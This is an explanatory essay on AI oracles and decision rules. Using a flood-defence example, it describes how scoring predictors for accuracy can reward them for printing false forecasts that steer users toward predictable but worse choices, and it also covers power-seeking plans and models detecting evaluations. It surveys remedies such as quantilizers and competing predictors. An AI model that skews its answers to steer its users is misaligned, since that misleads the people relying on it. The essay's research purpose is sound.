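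Perfect forecasts would eliminate the optimizer's curse, but the city could still choose badly if its outcome measure omits something that matters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of Jessica Taylor's research gives the example of a system whose goal is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash (MIRI's *New paper*, 2015).

Selection makes an omission worse if options that do well on the measure tend to do badly on what it leaves out. This may well be true of flood schemes, since water kept out of the city can flood homes downstream. Suppose that schemes flood an average of 100 downstream homes over ten years, with a standard deviation of 40, and that the correlation between how well a scheme protects the city and how many of those homes it floods is 0.5. With normal distributions and exact forecasts, the scheme that protects the city best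 floods an average of 128 downstream homes if it is picked from eight schemes, and 165 if it is picked from a thousand.

More accurate forecasting increases this harm. If half of the variance in the forecasts were error, the scheme picked from a thousand would flood about 146 homes instead of 165, because the city would be worse at finding the schemes that protect it best. Whether a longer menu harms or helps the villages depends on the correlation. If it were zero, the average number of flooded homes would stay at 100 for any size of menu. If the best schemes stored water in upstream reservoirs that protected everybody, a longer menu would help the villages too.

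A long menu may also contain a kind of scheme that nobody considered when choosing the measure. For example, the city could buy and demolish every building on the flood plain. Its chance of avoiding major flood damage would then be close to 1, because there would be little left to damage. The engineers would never have included this among their eight schemes, but a program that writes a thousand might, and the max rule would then select it based on a correct forecast.

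The obvious remedy is to ask about more outcomes, such as homes flooded downstream, cost, wildlife, and the number of residents who have to move. With ten outcomes, the eight questions become 80, which is still a manageable number for a machine. It is harder to decide how many flooded homes one percentage point of safety is worth, and the city has to do that before it can rank the options.

It could avoid some of this weighing by setting limits, such as rejecting any scheme with more than a 5% chance of flooding a village, but honest errors would then let some dangerous schemes through. If a hundred schemes each have a true 10% chance of flooding a village, and the forecast errors have a standard deviation of three percentage points, about five of the schemes will get forecasts below the limit. Any of those five could then win if it protects the city well. A list of questions also can't cover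 an outcome that nobody has thought of.

### Choosing at random from the top

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a remedy that does not require anyone to identify the omitted outcome. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution, such as the schemes competent engineers would ordinarily propose, weighted by how likely they are to propose each one. It ranks the schemes by forecast and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, using the same weights.

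Write $\gamma(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ can multiply an action's probability by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows what the harm is. Picking from the top 10% multiplies it by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100.

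Suppose engineers propose a thousand equally likely schemes, exactly one of which would cause a disaster. A random choice causes the disaster with probability 0.001. Choosing at random from the top 10% of forecasts raises that to at most 0.01. Choosing the scheme with the best forecast raises it to 1 if that scheme is the disastrous one.

With the original eight schemes, the city could toss a coin between the top two. Its chance of staying dry would be 0.61 instead of 0.62, and any hidden harm would be at most four times that of a random pick. Someone who has read the table still can't predict the coin toss, which accounts for one bit of the choice, so the answers supply at most two bits of selection instead of three. Choosing at random from the top schemes also reduces the optimizer's curse. For eight equally good schemes, the overstatement falls from 0.14 to 0.11. For a thousand, picking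 at random from the top 10% cuts it from 0.32 to about 0.18, and it stays near that figure however long the menu becomes.

The city might instead subtract points for unusual schemes and then take the top score. *When to use quantilization* explains that this rule lacks the guarantee because it still picks a single action, which could carry all of the hidden harm. Randomness protects the city by keeping the probability of each action low.

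Safety then depends on the trusted distribution. The argument for trusting human proposals is that people may forget to mention a danger when they specify a goal, but they should rarely cause it themselves. This is plausible for engineers who have built flood walls for years, but much less so for a list that a machine has just written. If one in five of the proposed schemes would flood a village, a fourfold increase could raise the chance of choosing such a scheme to 80%.

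Carey adds that the guarantee on overall results requires a limit on how much good the omitted outcomes can do. Suppose the engineers' usual schemes bring unmeasured benefits, such as irrigation, to some villages and equally large unmeasured harms to others, so that the two cancel on average. The top quarter might contain all of the harmful schemes and none of the beneficial ones, leaving the villages much worse off than a random choice from all the usual schemes would. If neither the hidden benefits nor the hidden harms have a limit, only imitation, which means choosing from the trusted distribution without ranking it, keeps a guarantee. If the harms have a limit but the benefits don't, either imitation or the max rule has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

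Carey also tested the method on three computer tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing pinball. The programs received a faulty score or, in pinball, a score that left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, the systems that maximised the given score did well on it but badly by the true standard. The quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human demonstrations, did better than these maximisers in every task. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, the quantilizer that used the top 1% was substantially better at hopping, but the quantilizers were somewhat worse at driving and pinball, even though pinball was the only task that met the condition for the guarantee. This was a modest test of the idea, because the programs only approximated true quantilizers and Carey ran each with just five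 random seeds.

Repeated choices can weaken the bound. If the city picks from the top two of eight every year for ten years, and the harm comes from a particular combination of works across those years, the factor of four compounds to $4^{10}$, or about a million. If each year's harm adds to the last, the factor stays at four. The city could keep the factor at four in both cases by ranking whole ten-year programmes and choosing once from the top quarter, but it would need a trusted distribution of programmes and would have to commit to one before seeing how the first year's works turned out.

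## When scoring for accuracy rewards steering the choice

Developers usually train and compare predictors by how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. When the forecasts also determine what people do, this can reward a predictor for getting some of them badly wrong. These errors, like honest ones, can decide which scheme the city builds.

The standard way to score a forecast is with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives an honest forecast the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect what happens. One example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.62 for staying dry scores $\ln 0.62 = -0.478$ if the city stays dry and $\ln 0.38 = -0.968$ if it floods. Scores closer to zero are better, and if the true chance of staying dry is 0.62, a forecast of 0.62 has the best expected score.

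Since the city builds only one scheme, it can mark only one of the eight forecasts. If that scheme's true chance is $p$, an honest forecast earns on average

$$p \ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

This average is worst at $p = 0.5$ and improves as the outcome becomes more certain, whether the certain outcome is good or bad.

| Scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of avoiding major damage | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
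| Average log score for an honest forecast | −0.664 | −0.673 | −0.677 | −0.688 | −0.692 | −0.673 | −0.619 | −0.500 |

An honest oracle gets Scheme 1 built and scores −0.664. It would score −0.500 if the city built Scheme 8, the worst on the list. It could make the max rule pick Scheme 8 by forecasting 0.20 for that scheme and 0.10 for every other. Only the Scheme 8 forecast would be scored, and it is exactly right, so the seven false forecasts don't lower the oracle's score. The city's chance of staying dry would drop from 62% to 20%.

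Steering raises the oracle's score only if the false forecasts are too low. The oracle could also get Scheme 8 built by printing 0.63 for it, but the city would then score that forecast, and the oracle's average score would be −0.888. A table with nothing above 0.20 would surprise the engineers, which gives the city some protection. If nobody has an independent estimate, the oracle can make any scheme win by lowering its forecasts for the rest, so it has all three bits of discretion.

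Scoring for accuracy doesn't always conflict with the user's interests. If Scheme 1 had a 0.95 chance of success, an honest forecast for it would score −0.199 on average, better than an honest forecast for any other scheme on the list. The conflict arises when the best option has an uncertain outcome and a worse one fails reliably.

Hudson gives a medical example in the 2025 version of *Joint Scoring Rules*. Some intensive-care patients have a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. Under the log score, an honest forecast scores −0.325 on average without the extra care and −0.500 with it. The predictor therefore scores best by reporting the true 90% for no extra care and an even higher figure for extra care. The hospital then withholds the care, and 90% of these patients die, as predicted.

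### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm first set out this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), and Hudson retells their example. A user chooses between two actions. Action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and Action 2 with probability 0.25. If the expert reports both figures honestly, the user takes Action 1, and the expert's average log score is

$$0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.5 \ln 0.5 = -0.693.$$

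If the expert reports 0.2 for Action 1 and the true 0.25 for Action 2, the user takes Action 2, and the average becomes

$$0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.75 \ln 0.75 = -0.562.$$

The misreport improves the expert's score and halves the user's chance of success.

Othman and Sandholm proved that when there is one expert and the user follows the max rule, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that the expert does best by reporting honestly and letting the user take the best action. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would leave every score unchanged.

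When a scoring rule makes honesty the single best policy for an ordinary forecast with two outcomes, an honest forecast's average score is a strictly convex function of the true chance, so its graph curves upward everywhere. Symmetry makes the graph equally high at chances such as 0.25 and 0.75, so its lowest point is at 0.5. If the best action has a 0.5 chance of success, the expert therefore gets a higher average score when any worse action is chosen.

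An asymmetric rule could favour success by giving it a higher score. But someone would then have to specify how much people value each outcome, and Hudson stresses that a symmetric rule avoids this.

Prediction markets pay traders for improving on the previous forecast, which creates a slightly different temptation to steer the choice toward an option whose forecast they can improve. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. A trader knows that A's true chance is 70% and that the figure for B is right. Honest trading earns nothing, because the manager hires B and cancels the bets on A. But if the trader raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the trader is paid for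 improving A's forecast. MetaDAO also cancels trades on the option it rejects, so its traders may sometimes face the same temptation.

### Giving every scheme a chance

Chen and colleagues' solution is to make every forecast one that the user might have to mark. The user draws an action at random, giving most of the probability to the best-looking one and at least a little to each of the others. Once the outcome is known, the user divides the ordinary score by the probability of the action drawn:

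$$S = \frac{1}{d_a}\, s(p_a, o)$$

Here $d_a$ is the probability of drawing action $a$, $p_a$ is the forecast for it, $o$ is the outcome, and $s$ is any scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting. An action with a 1% chance of being drawn therefore gets a weight of 100.

The weights exactly cancel the probabilities, so on average every action counts once, however unlikely the user is to take it. In the two-action example, an honest expert expects a total score of $-0.693 - 0.562 = -1.255$. An expert who reports 0.2 for Action 1 expects $-0.916 - 0.562 = -1.479$. Both totals stay the same whichever action the user favours, so steering the choice doesn't raise the expected score, and the false forecast now lowers it.

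Chen and colleagues also proved that a scoring formula can make experts strictly prefer honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the user will never take. Any given report then has the same expected score for both, so no formula can make each strictly prefer the truth. Tossing a coin between the top two schemes limits hidden harm, but it leaves the other six forecasts unscored.

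If the city gave a 1% chance to each of the seven lower schemes and the remaining 93% to Scheme 1, its chance of staying dry would be 60.8% instead of 62%. That seems a small loss, but the city would have to be willing to build Scheme 8 one time in a hundred. It would also have to give some chance to every other option on the menu, including any it knew to be disastrous.

Making those chances tiny creates another problem because it makes the weights enormous. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest probability a budget allows by dividing the largest possible payment before weighting by the budget. If an unweighted forecast can earn at most £1,000 and the city has £100,000, every scheme needs at least a 1% chance, so the menu can't contain more than a hundred schemes. In machine learning the constraint is data instead of money, and Hudson notes that arbitrarily small probabilities require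 arbitrarily large amounts of data.

Wang and Pfeiffer adapted the method to ordinary trading. A security that would normally pay $1 pays $100 if the user takes an action that had a 1% chance. Traders don't need to know the probabilities in advance, as long as they trust that none is zero. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) then used scores of this kind to train simulated agents that had to combine their information to reach a decision.

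It is harder to imagine people using the method. Chen and colleagues say that a manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer isn't credible, since managers prefer faster ones. A council's promise isn't credible either, since it would have to explain Scheme 8 to residents if it drew that one. Judges and officials often pass over the option with the best forecast, but the weights depend on the exact probability that they will take each option, which nobody knows.

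### Marking forecasts against a second opinion

The city could keep the max rule if it scored the forecasts against something it will observe no matter which scheme it builds. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest using a private signal that the user already has. For example, the city might commission a confidential engineering review of one scheme, without telling the oracle which, and ask the oracle what such a review would conclude about each of the eight. The city would then score the forecast for the reviewed scheme. Since the score doesn't depend on what the city builds, the oracle gains nothing by steering the choice.

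Wang and Pfeiffer tested the idea in simulations with two actions, in which every signal matched the true outcome two times in three. Their agents learned to do about as well as a statistical model that had all the information. A user who has no signal could pay one expert a share of the proceeds to act as an adviser, and score the other forecasters against the adviser's signal. This works only if the adviser and the forecasters don't collude.

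The main weakness is that the oracle learns to predict the review. If the engineers share a mistaken belief about floating barriers, the oracle scores best by forecasting their mistake. A noisy review also means that a smaller honest error can reverse the order of the schemes. If the review's verdict matches the eventual outcome two times in three, a scheme with a true chance of $p$ gets a favourable verdict with probability $(1+p)/3$. That is 0.540 for Scheme 1 and 0.533 for Scheme 2, so the gap shrinks from two percentage points to less than one.

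### Paying the expert a share

Companies often pay executives in shares so that the executives profit when the company does. Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every scoring rule that rewards both a good recommendation and an honest forecast works essentially this way. The expert recommends an action and receives or buys shares that pay according to the user's utility, a number measuring how good the outcome is for the user.

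Suppose the city offers a thousand shares, at prices that rise evenly from zero to £1, and each pays £1 if the city stays dry for ten years. An expert who recommends Scheme 1 will buy every share that costs less than 62p, because each is worth 62p on average. Buying 620 shares reveals the expert's forecast of 0.62 and brings an expected profit of about £192. An expert who recommended Scheme 8 would buy 200 shares and expect to make £20, so the best recommendation is now also the most profitable.

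This method avoids the impossibility result by giving up symmetry, since the shares pay after a dry decade but not after a flood. It also limits what the user can ask about. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such payments can strictly reward honesty about the recommended action's expected utility, but not about other features of the forecast, such as the chance of one particular outcome. Paying for those details as well would again favour predictable actions. In their example, which uses another common scoring rule, an action sure to lead to a bad outcome scores the full 1, while the best action, which leads to any of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, scores only $1/m$. The city loses nothing if it only distinguishes "dry" from "flooded". If it also wanted to know how likely a catastrophic flood was, compared with a merely expensive one, the shares couldn't separately reward an honest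 answer.

The user must also put a number on every outcome. If the shares pay for a dry city and ignore the villages, the expert profits from flooding the villages whenever that helps the city. Hudson adds that an outcome might change what the user values, or the user's ability to report those values honestly. When the expert is an AI system, shares also reward it for making something happen in the world, which people hoped to avoid by choosing an oracle instead of an agent.

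With several experts, the user also has to ban short-selling, which would let an expert profit when the project fails. Oesterheld and Conitzer derive this ban from their analysis, though ordinary financial markets allow short-selling.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution keeps the symmetric score and the max rule but uses at least two predictors. Each one's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals:

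$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a) + c$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $q_a$ is the true probability of each outcome under that action, $p_{i,a}$ is predictor $i$'s forecast for it, $n$ is the number of predictors, $s$ is an ordinary symmetric scoring rule and $c$ is a constant, which can be zero. With two predictors, each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering the user to a predictable action makes it easier for both to be accurate, so neither gains an advantage.

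The user needs a rule for combining forecasts that disagree. Hudson mainly studies an "optimistic" rule that takes the highest forecast for each action and then picks the action whose highest forecast is greatest. Three cases from the two-action example show how the competition works. In the first two, the rival is honest.

- A predictor that reports 0.2 for Action 1 changes nothing, because the rival's 0.5 still gets Action 1 chosen. The dishonest predictor then loses by 0.223.
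- A predictor that reports 0.6 for Action 2 does get it chosen, but the user marks that false forecast, and the predictor loses by 0.253.
- If both predictors report 0.2 for Action 1, the user takes Action 2 and both score zero. Either could then switch to the true 0.5, get Action 1 chosen and win by 0.223.

Hudson's proof generalises these cases. An equilibrium is a set of reports that no predictor can improve on by changing its own. In every equilibrium, each predictor's expected score is zero, because the scores always sum to zero and each predictor can guarantee itself at least zero. If one predictor overrates an action so much that the user picks it over the best one, another can report the truth about that action without changing the choice, and will score above zero. If one underrates the best action so that the user doesn't pick it, another can report the truth, get that action chosen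 and again score above zero. So neither situation is an equilibrium, and in any equilibrium the user takes the best action and all the forecasts for it are honest.

Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only this kind of competition gives the guarantee. Developers are therefore very unlikely to create the right incentive by accident.

The forecasts for rejected actions are less reliable, because modest errors in them still carry no penalty. Very large errors are risky, though. If one predictor gave 0.01 for Scheme 2, whose true chance is 0.60, the other could give 0.63, get it built and win by about 2.1 points. A user who wants honest forecasts for several actions can choose at random among them. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this never requires the user to give any chance to an action they would refuse to take.

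The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, steering can again improve a predictor's score relative to its rival's. Suppose one predictor knows that Action 1 has a 0.60 chance of success and Action 2 a 0.55 chance, while its rival's estimates are 0.50 and 0.30. If the informed predictor reports honestly, the user takes Action 1, and the predictor outscores its rival by 0.020 on average. If it reports only 0.50 for Action 1, the user takes Action 2, where the rival's estimate is much further from the truth, and the margin rises to 0.135. As with the two developers, the better-informed predictor gains most where its rival is least informed. Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, but lists relaxing the assumption as future work.

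### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated user with randomly generated preferences was more likely to take actions with better-looking forecasts, but didn't always take the best-looking one.

Hudson deliberately set up the training to reward steering. Developers normally train a network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's settings in whatever direction improves its score. Hudson let this process account for how changing the forecasts would affect the user's choice. A network could therefore improve its score either by forecasting better or by moving the user towards predictable actions.

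With ordinary scoring, the networks did both. Their accuracy on the actions the user took rose higher than under any other method. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and from then on the user's results stopped improving. Steering reinforced itself, because a poor forecast for an action made it more rewarding to keep the user away from that action, and improving the forecast would have made the user more likely to take it.

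Hudson compared this with two forms of competition. In one, the network competed against an identical copy of itself. In the other, Hudson used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run, to get two different forecasts from the same network. Under both methods, accuracy improved for all the actions, and the user's results kept improving past the point where they levelled off under ordinary scoring.

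A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Competition between differing forecasts removed the steering faster and more completely than ceasing to reward it. Hudson suspects this was because the user tried a wider range of actions. The results changed little when Hudson used another scoring rule, more than two forecasts, or a user who averaged them.

The results are encouraging for a toy problem, but the networks were small and the true probabilities came from another network. Hudson says the next step is to test in more complex settings, especially with real-world data.

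Competition also can't remove a preference that comes from outside the score. If two copies of a model both favoured Scheme 8 for some other reason, they could print the same false table, and each would still score zero.

### Forecasters with a stake in the result

Human experts often have reasons of their own to prefer one decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or hire a banquet hall if rain is likely. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may get a small kickback. The forecast can be checked against the weather wherever the ceremony takes place, so the forecaster's only reason to misreport is a personal interest in the hall being hired.

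Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the forecast chance of rain is above 40%, and the forecaster's kickback is worth £100. She pays the forecaster £1,000 minus a penalty of £1,000 times the squared error. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% loses £10 on average by reporting just over 40%, but gains the £100 kickback. Boutilier solves this with a compensation rule, which subtracts from the payment whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. If the mayor deducts £100 whenever she hires the hall, the false report only loses the forecaster £10, so the forecaster does best by reporting 30%.

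The mayor has to know how large the kickback is. If she deducts only £95, the forecaster still gains £5 by getting the hall hired, which makes a misreport of up to seven percentage points profitable. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 35% will exaggerate it, but one who believes it is 30% won't. Boutilier proves more generally that if the decision-maker is only slightly uncertain about the stake, the incentive to misreport is small, and a suitable payment rule then keeps the misreports small too. Small misreports also do limited damage, because they change the decision only near the threshold, where the mayor hardly minds which venue she gets.

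Without good information about the stakes, a city can only reduce the distortion. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, use the example of a city that asks several experts about extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some have ties to construction companies, and others own property that a barrier would make less valuable. If the experts' combined stakes may be as large as $\gamma$ and the city has $\beta$ to pay them, then in the worst case the spending will differ from what honest forecasts would have produced by at least

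$$\frac{\gamma}{\beta} \times \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity measures how strongly the decision responds to the forecasts. No finite budget brings this to zero. When spending rises in proportion to the average forecast, the sensitivity is roughly the square of the slope divided by the number of experts. A city that responds half as strongly therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. The max rule looks fragile by this standard, since near a tie the slightest change in a forecast switches the whole project.

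Outside bribery is easier to guard against than a stake an expert already has. A construction company has to pay for its bribes, so the city, if its budget is large enough, can make bribery cost more than the company would gain. Wüthrich and colleagues' payment method does this by concentrating the rewards for accuracy where changing the forecasts would change the decision most.

These solutions depend on knowing, or at least limiting, what the expert stands to gain, measured in the same units as the payment. An auditor could investigate a consultant's property and business ties, but it is much less clear how anyone would quantify a preference that a neural network picked up during training.

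### How a trained model might learn to steer

A predictor that learns only from past events gets no reward for steering, because its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Hudson lists four ways a model might come to steer even if nobody deliberately rewards it for steering, as the experiment did.

One is a search for the best-scoring report, which designers might build in or the model might learn. Another is generalisation. On past data, "report what is true" and "report what will score best" lead to the same forecasts, so training doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. They lead to different forecasts once the model advises a city and has learned that its answers affect what the city builds. Hudson also mentions selection by something other than gradient descent, such as developers keeping the best-scoring versions or clients choosing between suppliers, and the possibility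 that future developers will build powerful models by some other process.

Hudson's experiment shows what happens when training rewards steering, but it doesn't test any of these routes, so it leaves open how likely an ordinary forecasting model is to learn to steer.

Whether training rewards steering depends largely on how developers use the results of real decisions. If they use the outcome of Scheme 1 only to correct the forecast for Scheme 1, they don't reward steering. Reinforcement learning is riskier because it strengthens whatever outputs came before a high reward. If the reward is the score on whichever scheme the city built, it will strengthen tables that led cities to build predictable schemes. Developers can avoid this with consequence-invariant training, in which they never use the effects of releasing a prediction to reward or select the predictor.

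Clients choosing between forecasters could produce the same effect without anyone intending it. Imagine two forecasting companies that advise many cities like this one. One is honest, and its clients build Scheme 1. The other's model has somehow come to steer its clients to Scheme 8. After about 55 projects each, the steering company would have the better average log score roughly 98% of the time, and clients who chose by accuracy would move to it. About 80% of its clients' projects would end in major flood damage, compared with 38% of the honest company's. Clients who compared those results would notice the problem, unless they assumed that the steering company worked with cities on more dangerous rivers.

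## Who is doing the planning: the predictor, the user or the two together

Both the company whose model steers clients to Scheme 8 and its honest competitor sell a table of forecasts, and their clients build whichever scheme ranks highest. People who argue about oracles disagree about whether this makes both models agents, only the steering one, or neither.

### Agents by use and agents by training

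In the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* in 2025, one commenter claimed that a Scientist AI becomes an agent as soon as anyone runs the experiments it suggests or acts on its advice in any way. A forum user called raymond d argued for a similar view in more detail. The paper contrasts a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only labels things. Raymond d replied that anyone could train a classifier to sort chess moves by quality, and someone would only have to treat its labels as moves to turn it into a chess player. In his view, people can easily build an agent out of an oracle by accident, because the oracle's answers only need some consistent route to affect the world. That route doesn't need to include feedback, so the city would qualify even though it asks once and builds once.

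Another commenter replied that whether a model is an agent depends on how people made it, not on how they use it. Powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent aiming for Scheme 8 would therefore have to give different tables to a city that builds the top-rated scheme and a city that builds the bottom-rated one. An oracle's answers depend on a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond.

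The discussion also describes a scale of training methods. At one end, developers train a system over years, with many actions every second, on something like a company's share price, and almost certainly get a powerful agent. Reinforcement learning for the language models of 2025 sits several steps below that. At the other end, training depends only on the outputs, not on what they cause, which makes an agent much less likely. One reader objected that agency is useful, so a system trained at the safer end might need far more computing power to become equally capable, and the extra power could bring some of the agency back. As an extreme case, the reader imagined drawing a network's weights at random until the network happened to perform well. This method doesn't reward outcomes, but the reader doubted anyone would think it safer.

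Someone else asked whether an oracle trained only for truth could still push the world in some direction when people used it in the obvious way. The city example shows that it can, since an oracle that fills in the table honestly makes a dry decade more likely even though it cannot choose which scheme wins. Another participant suggested that a model and a way of using it might together be an agent, even if neither would count as one alone. The max rule is a good example of such a way of using a model, since picking the largest of eight numbers hardly counts as agency.

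### Danger in the search for plans

The commenter who defended oracles conceded that people could get more agency out of one by asking it for plans, but considered this much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. But Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argue that the danger lies in searching for any plan powerful enough to do something very hard, whoever carries it out. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, by the forum user Raemon, presents the argument through a fictionalised version of a real conversation with Wentworth.

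In a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work, most of the plans would fail. Most of those that might work would involve acquiring resources and power, because these help with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring power are bad for people, since it takes very little information to specify "get whatever the plan needs" and a great deal to specify everything that people value. An honest oracle that read out the top entry would therefore give people a dangerous plan, even though the list has no goals and nobody has acted yet.

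People could read the plans and throw out the bad ones, but how well this works depends on what share of the plans are good. Wentworth argues that people tend to picture a hundred plans of which perhaps half are reasonable, when the true share could be tiny. Suppose reviewers approve every good plan and catch 95% of the bad ones. If half of the plans are good, about 95% of those they approve will be good, but if one in a hundred is good, that falls to about 17%.

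Reviewers may also find the top-rated plans unusually hard to turn down. Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools versus agents* that plans selected for success will be hard to refuse. A plan that people reject or abandon doesn't succeed, so ranking plans by success favours those that people go through with.

This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a wall would give the city a 0.70 chance of staying dry if the council finished it and 0.20 if the council cancelled it halfway. The council would cancel one time in five, so the overall chance is 0.60. A second wall would give a 0.64 chance if finished and the same 0.20 if not, but its contract has a heavy cancellation penalty, so the council would cancel only one time in fifty. Its overall chance is 0.63, so it ranks first. The oracle's figures are correct, and the max rule selects the wall that is harder to cancel.

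The AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose debates with Yudkowsky had prompted the conversation, replied by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a chess grandmaster and solving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task. It clearly fails for chess, and Ngo was willing to concede it for the galaxy, so anyone using it to show that curing cancer is one of the dangerous tasks must give a further reason.

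Other readers argued that a chess program searches only among legal moves in a game isolated from the rest of the world, whereas founding a company is difficult and closely connected to the rest of the world. Ngo said this made sense, but asked why the danger should start at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level. He also thought that a highly agentic AI might do undesirable things when given almost any task, but that its behaviour was poor evidence of how the first AI able to do a particular task would behave. Evolution selected humans strongly for agency and hardly at all for abstract thought, so a machine might be better than humans at science while being much worse at seizing power.

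Wentworth's argument also depends on how plans get onto the list. Counting all possible plans shows what a search would find only if the search is about equally likely to find any plan. City engineers propose walls and reservoirs because they have built them before. When they write a menu of eight plans, the oracle has almost nothing to search, and the argument is weak. The argument is much stronger when a machine writes a menu of thousands, which might include demolishing every building on the flood plain. The danger then comes mainly from whatever generates the plans and from the rule that picks among them, so replacing the predictor with an honest one wouldn't remove it.

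### A causal test

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose a definition that makes the dispute easier to settle. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock just big enough to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

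Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to choosing left, it is an agent. The repeated trials matter because the mouse has to have some way of finding out that the world has changed. Moving the cheese once, without warning, would reveal nothing about its reasons.

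An oracle's action is to print a table, and the table affects the city's defences through the choice rule. The test is therefore to change the rule, let the oracle know, and see whether the table changes. An honest predictor prints

$$\hat p_a = P(\text{dry} \mid do(a))$$

for each scheme $a$. The city's rule $D$ doesn't appear in this formula. A predictor that maximises its expected score prints

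$$\hat p = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,s(p_{D(p)},\, o) \mid do(D(p))\,\big],$$

where $o$ is the outcome and $s$ is the log score. This formula depends on $D$, because the rule decides which forecast the city will mark.

| City's rule | Honest predictor prints | Score-maximising predictor prints |
|---|---|---|
| Build the scheme with the best forecast | The true table | 0.20 for Scheme 8 and less for all the others |
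| Build the scheme with the worst forecast | The true table | 0.20 for Scheme 8 and more for all the others |
| Draw a scheme by lot | The true table | The true table |

The score-maximising predictor is an agent by this definition and the honest one isn't, which agrees with the commenter who defended oracles.

The composite's action is the scheme that the city builds. Suppose the local quarry can supply only poor stone, and Scheme 1's true chance of keeping the city dry falls to 0.40. An honest predictor would print 0.40, and the max rule would pick Scheme 2. The composite would then have changed its action because the action's effects changed, so it is an agent whose goal is a dry city. The max rule alone isn't an agent, because it can't respond to the poor stone without the predictor.

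A composite that contains the score-maximising predictor is also an agent, but its goal is a predictable outcome. If the true chance for Scheme 8 rose to 0.50, this composite would abandon it and build Scheme 7 instead, because Scheme 7's failure is easier to predict.

Kenton and colleagues complicate the argument about use and training. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will go on operating it as before, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning are similar, because the finished network is fixed but training in a different environment would have produced a different one.

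A fixed model that has learned to print 0.20 for Scheme 8 and 0.10 for the rest might therefore keep printing those numbers after the city changes its rule. To find out whether training selected the numbers for their effects, developers would have to retrain the model for a city with a different rule or examine how the original training worked. Telling the finished model about a new rule is quicker but less reliable, because there is evidence, as Bengio and colleagues note, that AI systems can detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour.

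### When the truth depends on the answer

An honest forecast also changes when the world changes. Poor stone lowers the forecast for Scheme 1, and a careless version of the test would count this as an agent adapting. To avoid this, the test can keep what is being forecast fixed and change only how the city uses the forecast. The chance of staying dry if the city builds Scheme 1 is the same whether the city picked that scheme from a table or at random, so an honest predictor has no reason to change its forecast when the choice rule changes.

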